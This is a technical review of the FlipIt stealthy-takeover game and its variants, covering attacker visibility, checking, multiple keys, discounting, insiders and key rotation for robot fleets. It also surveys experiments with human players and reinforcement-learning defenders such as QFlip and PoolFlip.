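
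### When both players learn

In all these results the defender receives no feedback. Van Dijk and colleagues conjecture that feedback would let her do strictly better against a last-move attacker. They say they have strong evidence for this but leave it for later work. They consider the game hardest when both players adapt, and ask how far the players would cooperate. Two years after the paper appeared in print, *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* reported that the best reply to an adaptive opponent was still unclear and that equilibria between two adaptive players might exist.

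An equilibrium is easy to construct if both players have full-history feedback. Suppose each flip costs 1 and the players take turns, with the defender flipping at times 0, 200, 400 and so on, and the attacker at 100, 300, 500 and so on. Each has control half the time, spends 0.005 per unit of time on flips and nets 0.495. If either player sees an extra flip in the other's history, that player switches permanently to exponential play at a rate of 1, and the one who cheated can no longer make a profit. Any gain from cheating is temporary and doesn't affect the long-run average, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

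Last-move feedback makes this arrangement much harder to enforce. The defender could flip at 101, just after the attacker's turn, and again at 200 as agreed. When the attacker flipped at 300, he would learn only of the flip at 200, though she would have had control for nearly the whole time since his last flip. To catch her, he would have to make occasional extra flips at times she couldn't predict. If he flipped at 150, for example, he would learn of her flip at 101.

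Such a truce is a strange model for a stolen key, though it may suit two players who care only about their scores. The owner would be letting the thief read her messages half the time in return for fewer key changes, and most owners would value their secrets too highly to accept. In the game, such an owner's flip cost is very low relative to the value of control, so she would net more than 0.495 by driving him out, even with a schedule he could learn.

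## What happens when one rule is changed

The proofs so far vary only what the players know. Other researchers have changed FlipIt's rules, usually because some real system doesn't follow them. If a piece of advice stops being good when a rule changes, it depended on that rule. But most of these games change two or three rules at once, so it is rarely clear which one the advice depended on.

### When the attacker sees every flip

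A thief with a stolen password can learn of a reset without flipping, because his login fails. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, therefore let the attacker see each of the defender's flips as it happens, while she still sees none of his. They also make each attack take a random length of time and fail if she flips before it finishes. In addition to the attacker who targets her, they include many others who attack whatever they can reach, for example to send spam from other people's computers.

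Random gaps between flips protected the defender from a last-move attacker because he had to predict her next flip. An attacker who sees her flips doesn't need to predict them, so only the time his attacks take protects her. Against a periodic defender, he should either start an attack right after every flip or never attack, since waiting only shortens his time in control. Let F(a) be the chance that an attack takes no longer than a. If she flips every δ units of time, each attack gives him control for an average time equal to the integral of F(a) from 0 to δ, and he doesn't attack if that is less than the cost of an attack.

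If an attack is equally likely to take any time up to 10 days, the attacker's expected time in control during a gap of δ days is δ²/20, for gaps of up to 10 days. A 5-day gap therefore gives him 1.25 days on average. If the defender alternates between gaps of 2 and 8 days instead, he gets 0.2 and 3.2 days, an average of 1.7. Even spacing is again better for her, although he sees everything she does. Laszka and colleagues prove that her best reply is always either a periodic strategy or no flips at all, provided he draws his waiting times from one fixed distribution. Periodic flipping fails against a last-move attacker when attacks are instant because he can take control right after each flip, which he can't do when attacks take days.

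Suppose a flip costs the defender one day of control and an attack costs the attacker two. If he attacks after every flip, she does best to flip every 4.5 days. Each attack then gains him only one day, less than it costs, so he stops attacking. She then stops flipping, and he starts attacking again. Such a game can still have an equilibrium, although Laszka and colleagues conclude that it has none. Their own best-reply results allow one in which he attacks after only half of her flips, chosen at random. She then flips every 6.3 days, and each attack gains him exactly the two days it costs. His net gain is zero, though he controls the resource 16 percent of the time.

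In the original game, a defender who had driven the attacker out had no reason to keep flipping, and he could expect her to stop. Untargeted attackers, such as spammers, give her a reason to continue. Suppose they succeed once every ten days on average and do her as much harm per day as he does. She then flips every 5.3 days even if he never appears. An attack would gain him about 1.4 days, less than it costs, so he stays away for good.

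In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, Zhang, Zheng and Shroff keep the visible defender and the slow attacks but have one attacker instead of many. They object that FlipIt lets a player flip as often as is worthwhile, while an IT department can make only so many changes a week. They give the defender many independent resources, or nodes, and cap her total flip rate. They also cap how many nodes the attacker can be attacking at once.

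In this game too, periodic defence is a best reply to an attacker who draws his waiting times independently from one distribution, and such an attack is a best reply to periodic defence. Six types of equilibrium are known, and at least one provably exists whenever attacks take a fixed time. The attacker here, unlike the one in Laszka and colleagues' theorem, may choose for each node the probability of attacking after a flip.

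When the cap covers more than one resource, the defender must decide how to divide her flips among them. In one example, two keys are worth 4 points and 1 point a day, the attack times are the same as before, and the thief attacks both keys after every change. The defender can make three changes every ten days. A key worth r that she changes every δ days loses her rδ/20 points a day, and her total loss is smallest when she divides the changes in proportion to the square roots of the keys' values. The key worth four times as much therefore gets twice as many changes. She should change it every 5 days and the other every 10, for a loss of 1.5 points a day, compared with 1.67 for an even split.

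### Looking before flipping

It seems that a computer's defender could avoid wasted flips by searching the logs first and reinstalling only if she found an intruder. *Are We Compromised?* (Pham and Cid, 2012) adds this option to the game. The player checks at regular intervals, spends u points on each check, and flips at once if the check shows a loss of control.

Checking and then flipping gives the same time in control as flipping blindly at the same rate, because a blind flip by the player in control changes nothing. Only the bill differs. A defender who checks more often than the attacker flips pays for α0 checks but only α1 flips:

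β0 = 1 − α1/(2α0) − uα0 − k0α1

The table takes the earlier example, in which a flip costs her 1 and the attacker flips every 8 units.

| Defence | Best interval | Share of time in control | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind flips | 4 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Checks that cost 0.5 | 2.8 | 82% | 0.52 |
| Checks that cost 0.25 | 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| Checks that cost 0.1 | 1.3 | 92% | 0.72 |

Pham and Cid prove that checking is at least as good as blind flipping whenever a check costs a quarter of a flip or less, and never better when it costs as much as a flip. Between those two prices the answer depends on the attacker. Checking wins only if

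α1 ≤ 2(√k0 − √u)²/k0²

If a check costs half as much as a flip, checking first is worthwhile for the defender only against an attacker who flips no more than once every 5.8 units of time. Against a faster attacker, she would find she had lost control so often that she might as well flip without checking.

The attacker can check too, often at almost no cost, by trying a stolen password or reconnecting to a back door. This makes him harder to drive out. To do so, the defender needs a rate of 1/(2k1) if each check costs him at least a quarter as much as a flip. By Pham and Cid's formula, the rate she needs rises towards 1/k1, the rate that drives out a last-move attacker, as the cost of his checks falls to zero.

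If both players check who has control before flipping, the equilibrium disappears. The slower player always finds that control is lost, and so pays for both a check and a flip every time. A player who is already faster than the opponent has no additional losses to reverse, so going faster adds only the cost of more checks. A player who finds it worthwhile to match the opponent's rate will therefore find it worthwhile to exceed it, and otherwise does better to drop out. Once one player drops out, the other has no reason to keep checking, which gives the first a reason to return. Pham and Cid conclude that no pair of fixed rates is stable, and advise defenders to keep monitoring attack statistics.

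Pham and Cid consider checks that can miss an intruder. Each check detects a loss of control with probability p, and an intruder who escapes one check escapes all the others until he next acts. Checking can then do worse than blind flipping against an attacker who rarely moves, because a missed intruder stays for a long time, while a blind flip removes him even if he is undetected. Suppose p is 0.9, a check costs 0.1, a flip costs 1, and the attacker flips only every 200 units of time. The defender nets 0.90 by flipping blindly and about 0.87 by checking. Pham and Cid also assume that spending more on a check improves detection, with diminishing returns. Their condition for preferring checks can then hold only if a check with a 50% chance of detection costs less than a quarter as much as a flip.

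In another version, the defender spends money after each clean-up to make the next attack more expensive. If every dollar raises the attacker's cost by the same amount, the defender should spend enough after the first break-in to make a second one unprofitable. If each round of hardening can add at most one unit to the attacker's cost, and the first attack would net 2.5 units, the attacker will succeed at least three times however much the defender spends. In both cases the contest eventually ends, whereas in FlipIt it never does.

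None of this helps the owner of a decryption key, who has nothing to inspect.

### Two keys instead of one

If an attacker needs two keys, the timing of the flips matters as well as their number. In *FlipThem*, the attacker controls a system when he controls either all of its resources (the AND model) or at least one (the OR model). Players lose points for every resource they flip, even when they flip several at once.

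In an example of the AND model with two keys, the defender changes each key every 2 units of time and the attacker steals each one every 5, so the attacker has any given key a fifth of the time. *FlipThem* compares players who flip all resources together with players who time each one independently. A defender can also alternate, changing one key halfway between two changes of the other. The table shows how much of the time the attacker has both keys.

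| | He steals both together | He steals them at unrelated times |
|---|---|---|
| She changes both together | 20% | 5.3% |
| She changes them at unrelated times | 13.3% | 4% |
| She alternates | 10% | 3.3% |

All the defences in the table cost the same, and so do all the attacks. When the attacker steals both keys together, he holds both until the defender next changes either one. On average, that takes 1 unit of time if she changes both together, two thirds of a unit if she times the changes to each key independently, and half a unit if she alternates between the keys.

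Alternating also lets the defender drive out an attacker who always takes both keys together, using half as many key changes as she would need with a single key. Stealing both keys costs the attacker 2k1, so she only has to change one of them every 4k1 units of time. With a single key, she has to change it every 2k1 units.

In the OR model the roles swap, and the attacker should alternate between the keys because he needs only one. If the defender changes both keys together, he has at least one key 40 percent of the time by alternating and 20 percent by stealing both together. An analyst who treated the keys as two separate games of FlipIt would calculate the right share for each key but could still choose a poor timetable.

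The single-resource results still hold in one case, when both players always flip every resource at once, because the game is then ordinary FlipIt with the costs added together. Flipping at regular intervals is also still weak against an attacker who learns the schedule.

Many systems fall between the two models. *Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2015) considers attackers who need to control some minimum number of resources. One of its examples is multi-party computation, in which several servers compute on data that no single server can read. The computation stays secure until an attacker has compromised more than a set number of servers. If an attacker controls each of five servers a fifth of the time, independently, he controls all five 0.03 percent of the time, at least three 5.8 percent of the time, and at least one 67 percent of the time.

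### When sooner counts for more

Merlevede and colleagues discount future gains and costs at a rate r, so a gain or cost t units of time ahead counts for e^(−rt) of what it would count now. Holding the resource forever is then worth only as much as holding it for 1/r units of time without discounting. If value shrinks by 10 percent a month, 1/r is about 9.5 months.

If future gains are discounted at rate r, an attacker whose flip costs more than 1/r never flips, even if nobody defends the resource and regardless of what he might learn by playing. In FlipIt he would always flip an undefended resource, because the cost of a single flip averages out to zero over infinite time. Merlevede and colleagues consider the possibility that an attacker stays out essential to a realistic model, since most attackers leave most systems alone. It also lets the defender secure the resource without flipping,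 by raising the attacker's cost per flip above 1/r.

For cheaper attacks, discounting favours the defender because she starts in control, when the resource is worth most. If both players use exponential strategies and discount equally, the attacker's discounted share of control is

α1/(α0 + α1 + r)

If the attacker discounts future control at rate r, he loses exactly as much as he would if the defender made r extra flips per unit of time. If both players flip once per unit on average and the value of control halves with each unit, the attacker gets 37 percent of the total value instead of 50 percent.

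When players value the future less than the present, the periodic game no longer always has a single equilibrium. Merlevede and colleagues give an example with three, in which a flip costs the defender 0.101 and the attacker 0.18. The defender values the next unit of time at 99 percent of the present one, and the attacker values it at 7 percent.

| Defender's flip rate | Attacker's flip rate | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
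|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2.30 | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The paper's table lists the defender's benefit in the first equilibrium as 0 and the middle equilibrium as her favourite. By the paper's formula, that benefit is 0.94, because she controls the resource during the only period she cares about and the attacker controls it afterwards. Both players therefore prefer the first equilibrium, as in the paper's corresponding example with exponential play. Although the attacker's flips cost more than the defender's, his benefit is positive in all three equilibria, which it could not be in the undiscounted equilibrium.

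Regular flipping keeps some of its advantage. Against an exponential defender, a periodic attacker always does better than an exponential one flipping at the same rate. Merlevede and colleagues attribute part of this to the first flip, which comes after half an interval on average for the periodic attacker and after a whole interval for the exponential one. Suppose the defender flips at a rate of 1 and the attacker at 0.25, each of the attacker's flips costs 0.18, and the value of control halves with each unit of time. The attacker nets 0.08 with exponential play and 0.10 with periodic play, but 0.32 if he flips at the start and plays exponentially after that. When early control is worth so much more, the timing of the first attack matters far more than the spacing of later ones.

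One awkward result carries over to the discounted game. Merlevede and colleagues prove that it never has an equilibrium in which the defender flips and the attacker doesn't, because a defender who faces no attacks has no reason to keep flipping.

### An insider who leaks

Jiao and colleagues add an insider who takes or leaks a share γ of whatever the defender controls but can't change who is in control.

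The periodic equilibrium survives with one substitution. If a quarter of the value leaks away, she is in the same position as a defender without an insider whose flips cost a third more, because each flip costs as much as before and wins her only three quarters as much. Her benefit, when she has one, is

β0 = 1 − γ − k0/k1

In the earlier example, with flip costs of 1 for the defender and 1.5 for the attacker, the defender netted 0.33. When a quarter of the value leaks, she still flips every 3 units of time, but the attacker flips every 3.4 units instead of every 4.5, and her net falls to 0.08. When a third or more leaks, she nets nothing.

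Jiao and colleagues' most surprising result is that a defender may gain when her own flips cost more. In their model, a malicious insider pays a price for stealing and earns more the longer the defender is in control, so the insider steals only if the fraction of time the defender is in control exceeds that price. Suppose the price is 0.7, the insider can take at most a quarter of what the defender earns from control, and each of the attacker's flips costs 1.2. If each of the defender's flips costs 0.5, she is in control 72 percent of the time, the insider steals, and she nets 0.33. If each costs 0.75, she is in control 69 percent of the time, the insider does not steal, and she nets 0.375.

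A defender would be mistaken to raise her flip cost on purpose. At a flip cost of 0.25, she would net 0.54 even with the insider stealing as much as possible. A higher cost helps her only if it happens to push her share of control below the insider's price, which a real defender is unlikely to know.

They also prove that the probability of a careless insider has no effect on the equilibrium. This follows from the assumption that the insider leaks the same share whether malicious, bribed or careless. The assumption is doubtful because there is no reason to expect someone who leaks by accident to leak exactly as much as a thief would choose to steal.

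### When the prize itself changes

An attacker can do more damage in an hour of controlling a power station if he has already pushed it out of balance, and counting only the hours of control would miss this. Banik and colleagues therefore add a physical process to the game. The process has a state x, such as the distance between a voltage and its target, and at each step the defender incurs a penalty proportional to x². If x grows by 20 percent a step while the attacker is in control, her penalty at the third step is about three times as high as before he took over.

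Their game drops much of FlipIt along the way. It is zero-sum and has a fixed last step, and the players can tell where the contest stands. The players move between the nodes of a network, with the attacker trying to climb to costlier ones. At the lowest node she must decide at each step whether to pay d to guard it, and he must decide whether to pay a to attack. Let S be how much a successful attack would raise her future costs. If S exceeds both d and a, then in equilibrium

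she guards with probability 1 − a/S, and he attacks with probability d/S

With S = 10, an attack cost of a = 4 and a guarding cost of d = 2, the defender guards 60 percent of the time and the attacker attacks 20 percent of the time. If guarding at this step cost her 4, she would guard just as often, but he would attack 40 percent of the time. Her probability depends on his cost because it has to leave him indifferent between attacking and waiting. In the periodic equilibrium of FlipIt, the defender's flip rate also depends on the attacker's cost when her flips cost less than his.

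For a process whose state is a single number x, Banik and colleagues find that the best probabilities of guarding and attacking don't depend on x. This is because they assume that the costs of both moves grow with x², as the other costs in the game do. If a takeover cost the same however far the voltage had drifted, x would no longer cancel out, and the players would have more reason to act when the drift was already large.

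In *A Re-Keying Game for Encrypted Multi-Agent Control under Persistent Threats*, Damera and Baras (2026) also make a key's ideal lifetime depend on a physical system. They cite FlipIt as related work but base their game instead on models of attacks on robots in which an intruder first listens and then does damage. The game has no flips, and the attacker gets the key gradually by watching its owner use it.

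Their example is a fleet of 196 robots escorting a convoy. A coordinator computes their movements on encrypted positions without decrypting them, and each robot decrypts its own instructions. The decrypted values contain small errors from which an eavesdropper can eventually work out the key. The robots hide the errors by adding random noise, but too much noise spoils the formation. One key is safe to use for

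Q = σ²/(c · 2^ν · B²)

control cycles, where σ is the size of the added noise, B is a limit on the errors, ν is the desired security in bits, and c grows with the number of values that the robots decrypt per cycle. Doubling the noise makes a key last four times as long, and each extra bit of security halves its life. After Q cycles the guarantee lapses, though the eavesdropper may not have the key.

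The pattern of communication determines how much noise the formation can tolerate. With 196 robots and equally fast recovery from disturbances, a day's mission needs about 7 keys if every robot's movements depend directly on every other's, and 131 if the robots are linked only through one hub. FlipIt cannot produce these key lifetimes because it leaves out how heavily the owner uses the key. Most of the key changes would also count as wasted under FlipIt, since nobody had stolen the key yet, even though every change here makes the eavesdropper start again.

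In the second phase, the attacker falsifies the robots' position readings. As in FlipIt, the operator tries to deter him by making a commitment in advance, in this case to slightly less noise, which leaves more room for error in the formation. When the robots form a grid whose edges join up, reducing the noise by 1.4 percent is enough to deter him and takes about 0.04 extra keys a day. When they form a ring, no reduction deters him, but 2.8 extra keys a day cut the damage to about a seventh. Unlike a thief who reads a company's rotation policy, this attacker can check the commitment by measuring the noise.

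### Which conclusions depend on which rule

| FlipIt conclusion | Change that overturns it | Changes it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Random gaps protect against an attacker who learns when the defender flips | He sees flips as they happen | An insider |
| The player with the dearer flip nets zero | Discounting; checks by both players | An insider, after adjusting the defender's cost |
| A defender who has driven the attacker out will stop flipping | A crowd of other attackers | Discounting |
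| Even spacing is best when the attacker can't exploit it | Discounting, in some cases | Visible flips with slow attacks; capped flip rates |
| Frequent enough flips make attacks unprofitable | None of these, if she can afford the flips | Visible flips; checks; two keys; an insider |

The insider is in the top row because of the scoring. A leak makes control worth less to the defender, but it doesn't help an outside attacker predict her next flip.

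The exact equilibrium rates carry over least well to other versions of the game. They hold only for blind flips, a long-run average and a single resource, and changing any of these can remove the equilibrium or add others. The advice to randomise applies only against an attacker who finds out about a flip late and can strike instantly once he does. A regular schedule works better against a password thief whose login fails the same day and who then needs a week to get back in.

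The defender's strategy of moving fast enough to drive the attacker out works under more versions of the rules than any other strategy in the game. The speed required varies with the rules, but it always depends on what an attack costs the attacker, which the defender still has to guess.

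## Experiments with people and with learning programs

Most experiments on FlipIt have tested whether people or computer programs learn to flip just after an opponent who flips at regular intervals. People found this hard in 20-second games. Programs come close to perfect timing, but only after far more practice than the owner of a key will get.

### Twenty seconds against a computer

Nochenson and Grossklags recruited 310 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person played six rounds of 20 seconds, the first for practice. Participants started every round in control, like the defender in FlipIt. In each round, their computer opponent flipped at a fixed interval of 1 to 5 seconds, starting 0.1 to 4.1 seconds into the round. The interval and the time of the first flip changed from round to round. The instructions didn't mention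 that the opponent was a computer. A timeline on the screen showed every move up to the participant's latest flip, so participants had full-history feedback.

Participants earned 100 points for each second of control and lost 100 points for each flip. They got 50 cents for taking part. Each of the five paid rounds added 10 cents for a tie with the computer, plus one cent for every 100 points ahead or minus one cent for every 100 points behind. No round could pay less than zero.

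Because pay depended on the difference between the two scores, the task was zero-sum (apart from the floor at zero), unlike FlipIt. Each second of control counted twice, once as the participant's gain and once as the computer's loss, so a flip was worthwhile if it gained more than half a second of control, rather than the full second needed in FlipIt. The computer's spending also helped the participant. Someone who never flipped against a computer that flipped at seconds 1, 2, 3 and so on would have finished 100 points ahead and earned 11 cents, more than for a tie. Participants also had no reason to drop out, since a well-timed flip was worthwhile even against the fastest computer. The experiment therefore can't show whether people know when to drop out, or whether two players would flip less often to save each other money.

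Participants earned an average of 11 cents. A participant who flipped just after each of the computer's flips would have had control for nearly the whole round and earned almost 30 cents, because the two players' flip costs would have cancelled out. Someone who flipped as often as the computer but ignored timing would have averaged about 12 cents, all of it from the head start.

Participants earned a mean bonus of $0.58 over the five rounds, compared with $0.50 for ties and almost $1.50 for perfect play. The best participant earned $1.29 and the worst $0.10. The mean of $0.58 seems slightly too high, because Nochenson and Grossklags report means of $0.56 for men and $0.52 for women, which would make the overall mean about $0.55.

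### What helped the participants

Nochenson and Grossklags gave six groups different information about the computer in advance. They estimated the effects with a regression, a statistical model that separates the influence of several factors. The last column of the table shows how much pay rose from one round to the next for a 30-year-old, calculated from their coefficients.

| What participants knew about the opponent | Extra pay per round (cents) | Gain from each round of practice (cents) |
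|---|---|---|
| It might adapt to their moves | (baseline) | 0.1 |
| It did not adapt | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| It flipped at equal intervals | 1.45 | −0.1 |
| It did not adapt; its average rate | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| It flipped at equal intervals; its rate | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| It flipped at equal intervals; its rate and first flip | 1.45 | 0.7 |

Nochenson and Grossklags conclude that more information is generally better, but earnings did not always rise with information. The fifth group knew everything the third group knew, plus the computer's rate, yet it earned less. The estimates for the second and fifth groups are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The last group could calculate every flip in advance but earned only 1.45 cents more per round than the people who knew nothing, while perfect play would have earned almost 20 cents more than the average. The last group learned fastest, so some of its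 members may have needed a few rounds to see how to use the numbers.

The computer's speed mattered more than any of this information. Participants earned 1.2 cents more per round for each extra second between the computer's flips, a difference of almost 5 cents between the fastest computer and the slowest. The estimates leave out rounds that paid nothing, and so exclude some of the worst play.

Older participants earned less and learned more slowly. According to the regression, someone twice as old as another participant earned 0.8 cents less per round and gained 0.4 cents less from each round of practice. In the group with no information, the gain from practice falls to zero at about age 36. But fewer than 15 percent of the participants were over 40, so the experiment provides little evidence about older people.

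Participants also completed a questionnaire measuring "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. A score one standard deviation above average was associated with earning only 0.3 cents more per round. Women earned 0.4 cents less per round than men with otherwise similar characteristics, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in total bonuses, however, was statistically significant.

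The games lasted twenty seconds, which left players little time for arithmetic. Nochenson and Grossklags expected that nearly everyone would find the right reply in longer games, but they did not test this. An administrator can have weeks to plan the next key change, so these results are better evidence about quick reactions than about key rotation.

### Playing from memory

Participants in the first experiment could read the computer's interval off the timeline. In *How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game* (2014), Grossklags and Reitter added a second experiment without the timeline. After a takeover, its 151 participants saw only when they had lost control and how many flips the computer had wasted since then. To predict the next flip, they had to remember earlier ones. After Grossklags and Reitter removed five people from the first experiment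 because they had taken part twice, the two experiments had 456 participants and 2,736 rounds, including practice.

Without the timeline, participants earned 1.9 cents less per round, which would bring the average slightly below the payment for a tie. Participants in both experiments improved with practice. For a participant of average age (29.5) with a typical risk score, Grossklags and Reitter's regression gives an improvement of about 0.4 cents a round, or 2 cents over the whole session, and their graphs show a rise of about that size. They report about 2 cents a round, which is far too high. The effect of practice in their regression depends on the logarithm of age, and 2 cents is the value at age one, where the logarithm is zero.

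They similarly report that a need for cognition one standard deviation above average was worth 0.8 cents a round, but this holds only for people whose willingness to take risks was very close to average. For a typical participant, the equation gives about 0.3 cents, as in the earlier analysis.

A second questionnaire measured people's willingness to take risks. Risk matters in this task because the best moment to flip is just after the computer does, and the worst is just before. Suppose the computer flips every 3 seconds. A participant who flips a tenth of a second after it gains 2.9 seconds of control, but one who flips a tenth of a second before it gains only 0.1. A cautious player can aim to flip later, giving up some control but rarely flipping too early.

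In the second experiment, people who liked risk flipped early at first and late by the end. Cautious people did the opposite. Over both experiments, the risk-takers did better than the cautious only in the last two rounds. Grossklags and Reitter suggest that people fall back on their usual attitude to risk while a task is new and rely on it less as they learn. This explanation fits the data, but they chose how to transform the risk scores after looking at the results, and they say the findings are only correlations. A new experiment would have to confirm the pattern before a company used it to choose who guards its systems.

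### Attackers with different personalities

In a 2018 experiment, Basak, Černý and colleagues studied whether a defender could do better by recognising different types of attacker (*An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*). The 155 participants, who played the attacker, first filled in a questionnaire on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, personality traits that psychologists associate with deceiving and harming others. They then played six games, three against a defender who moved at random and three against one who followed a precomputed equilibrium strategy.

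The game is only loosely related to FlipIt. It had six computers, each with its own value and flip cost, and lasted five rounds. In each round both players picked a computer simultaneously, then saw what the other had done. Because every move was visible by the end of the round, the experiment could not test how people cope with stealth. It also tested their choice of target more than their timing.

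Basak and colleagues described the attackers' play with a quantal response model, in which people choose better moves more often but not always. The parameter λ measures how strongly they favour the better move. In the model, if one move is worth 10 points more than another, people are e^(10λ) times as likely to choose it. Basak and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups by how they had played against the equilibrium defender, and found λ values of 0.006, 0.11 and 0.23. The third group was therefore about ten times as likely to choose the move worth 10 points more, while the first group was almost equally likely to choose either.

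The defender's expected score was higher when she planned for attackers who make mistakes than when she planned for perfectly rational ones. Sorting the attackers into three groups, whether by their play or by their personality scores, barely raised it further. Basak and colleagues attribute this to the model, which reduces a person's way of playing to one number. The groups did play differently, so a richer model might still help. A real defender would also have to work out an intruder's type without a personality questionnaire.

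### QFlip: learning by trial and error

Computer programs can play far more rounds than people. QFlip, which Oakley and Oprea presented in 2019, was the first program to learn FlipIt by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that brought more reward.

QFlip plays in whole time steps. At each step it observes how long ago it last flipped, how long ago the opponent's last known flip was, or both, depending on the version. It then either waits or flips. For each situation s and action a it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good that action is, and after each step it updates the estimate:

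new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + (r + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q(s, a))/(n + 1)

Here r is the reward just received, n is the number of earlier updates to this estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. QFlip usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes it acts at random to discover better moves. The more often it has met a situation, the less often it acts at random there.

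Oakley and Oprea gave QFlip a fixed reward for each kind of move, because it can't calculate the control a flip will gain minus its cost without knowing when the opponent will flip next. The reward is 0 for waiting, −k for a wasted flip, and (ρ − k)/c for a takeover, where k is the cost of a flip, ρ is the opponent's average interval between flips, and c is a scaling constant that they set to 5. If a flip costs 25 and the opponent flips every 50 steps on average, the reward is 5 for a takeover and −25 for a wasted flip.

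With these rewards, QFlip can learn the best reply to a periodic opponent. Suppose QFlip observes only the time since the opponent's last known flip, and γ is zero, so that each estimate is an average of past rewards. Flipping up to 50 steps after the opponent's last known flip is always wasteful, so its estimate is −25. Flipping at step 51 is always a takeover, because the opponent has just flipped again, so its estimate is 5. Waiting has an estimate of zero. After trying the earlier flips, QFlip avoids them and flips at step 51 every time. Oakley and Oprea proved that the probability of QFlip reaching this strategy approaches 1.

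In simulations of this example, the best possible benefit was 0.48 per step, and QFlip averaged between 0.465 and 0.478 with most settings. Oakley and Oprea report that QFlip did 5 to 50 percent better than Greedy, the rule of thumb that looks only one flip ahead, at various flip costs below 45. The 50 percent figure seems too low. They also report that Greedy mistakenly gives up in half of its games at a cost of 25, so QFlip's average benefit there should be about twice Greedy's.

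Against an opponent whose gaps between moves were equally likely to be any length within a range, the version of QFlip that observes both times did 15 percent better than Greedy. QFlip also learned to play almost as well as possible against opponents whose gaps followed an exponential distribution. In these tests, every opponent drew its gaps from one fixed distribution and never reacted to QFlip.

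Oakley and Oprea stress that QFlip, unlike Greedy, needs no prior knowledge of the opponent's strategy. In the simulations, however, they calculated ρ from the opponent's true settings instead of having QFlip estimate it during play, so QFlip started with one useful fact about each opponent.

The amount of practice QFlip needed is a bigger obstacle. With the best settings, it took about 8,000 steps to approach the best reply to the periodic opponent, which flipped 160 times during those steps. If a thief stole a key once a month, 160 thefts would take more than 13 years. Against an exponential opponent that flipped every 100 steps on average, QFlip needed up to four million steps, or about 40,000 opponent flips, when its own flips had a high cost.

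Greige and Chin replaced QFlip's table of estimates with a neural network, which can estimate values for situations that did not come up in training. Their program played the defender, who wins ties, so its best reply to a periodic attacker was to flip in the same step as the attacker. Flipping one step earlier was the worst choice. The program learned to time its flips correctly and did better than Greedy against both periodic and exponential attackers. In games with up to three opponents, it also scored higher than each of them.

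When a flip cost 4 points and the attacker flipped every 3 or 4 steps, the program learned to stop flipping and finished with a score of zero. Greige and Chin had expected it to match the attacker's pace and wanted to prevent later versions from giving up. But the program was right to stop under the game's scoring, because each flip would have gained it at most the 4 points it cost. If a real defender should keep flipping in that position, control is worth more to her than the scoring reflects, and her flip cost should be set lower.

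### Training against a pool of attackers

QFlip and the program by Greige and Chin learned by playing against the same opponent they were tested on. A real defender needs a strategy that works before the attacker's behavior is known. *PoolFlip* addresses this problem with a training environment and a method, Flip-PSRO, that prepares one defender for many attackers.

A game of PoolFlip lasts 100 steps in the main experiments, and a player earns one point per step in control. Besides flipping, which costs 2 points, and doing nothing, which is free, a player can check who has control, which costs 1. The training pool contains five attackers:

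- one flips every 4 steps
- one flips in bursts
- one flips at random, with a probability that grows with the time since its last flip
- two check at regular intervals and flip after finding that they have lost control, one of them sooner than the other

Flip-PSRO trains a neural network as the defender against attackers drawn from this pool. After each stage of training, it tests the defender against every attacker and uses the results to choose the mix of attackers for the next stage. In one version, the mix is based on the share of games the defender wins against each attacker, where a win means having control for more than 50 percent of the steps. Another version uses a threshold of 70 percent.

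The table compares the defenders. The seven new attackers in the last column did not appear in training.

| Defender | Average score, training attackers | Time in control, training attackers | Average score, new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | – | – |
| Best hand-written rule | 13.8 | – | – |
| Trained on one attacker after another | 23.2 | – | 14.2 |
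| Flip-PSRO, all attackers equally likely | 25.8 | 61% | 27.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, 50 percent target | 31.1 | 76% | 32.3 |
| Flip-PSRO, 70 percent target | 27.4 | 81% | 20.1 |

Training on one attacker after another produced a defender that adapted to the latest opponents and did poorly against new ones. The best version of Flip-PSRO scored more than twice as much as that defender against the new attackers. Raising the target from 50 to 70 percent gave the defender more time in control against the attackers it knew, but lowered its score against both known and new attackers.

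The new attackers are only the old types with different intervals or longer bursts, but even small changes could sharply lower the defender's score. The version with the 70 percent target scored 43.5 against an attacker that flipped every 4 steps, as in training, and 47.2 against one that flipped every 8, but only 4.2 against one that flipped every 6. An attacker that flips less often should be easier to hold off, and a defender that flipped in the same steps as the 6-step attacker would have scored about 67. The network seems to have learned a rhythm of 4 steps that also suits an interval of 8. The 50 percent version did better, with 29.6, but still earned less than half of what was possible.

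The experiments also support Pham and Cid's result that checking is worthwhile when its cost is low enough. When a check cost half as much as a flip, hand-written rules that never checked did best. When it cost a twentieth as much, the best rule was to check at every step and flip as soon as control was lost.

### When both players adapt

None of the studies with people matched two people against each other. An experiment in which the opponent follows a fixed schedule can't show whether players would reach the periodic equilibrium, because only one side can adjust. The defender in Basak and colleagues' experiment came closest to an adapting opponent, but it followed an equilibrium strategy computed in advance and did not learn from the attackers' mistakes.

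*PoolFlip* contains two exceptions among programs. The simpler one pits two "retaliating" players against each other. This hand-written rule makes a player flip more often after losing control and less often while keeping it, down to half the interval it started with. The defender's average score depended heavily on how fast the players started:

| Starting interval of both players | Defender's score over 100 steps |
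|---|---|
| 8 steps | 1 |
| 4 steps | −46 |
| 2 steps | −100 |

In the last case the defender ended up flipping at every step. She earned 100 points by keeping control throughout but spent 200 on flips. The rule responds to aggression but includes no check on whether control is still worth the points spent on flips.

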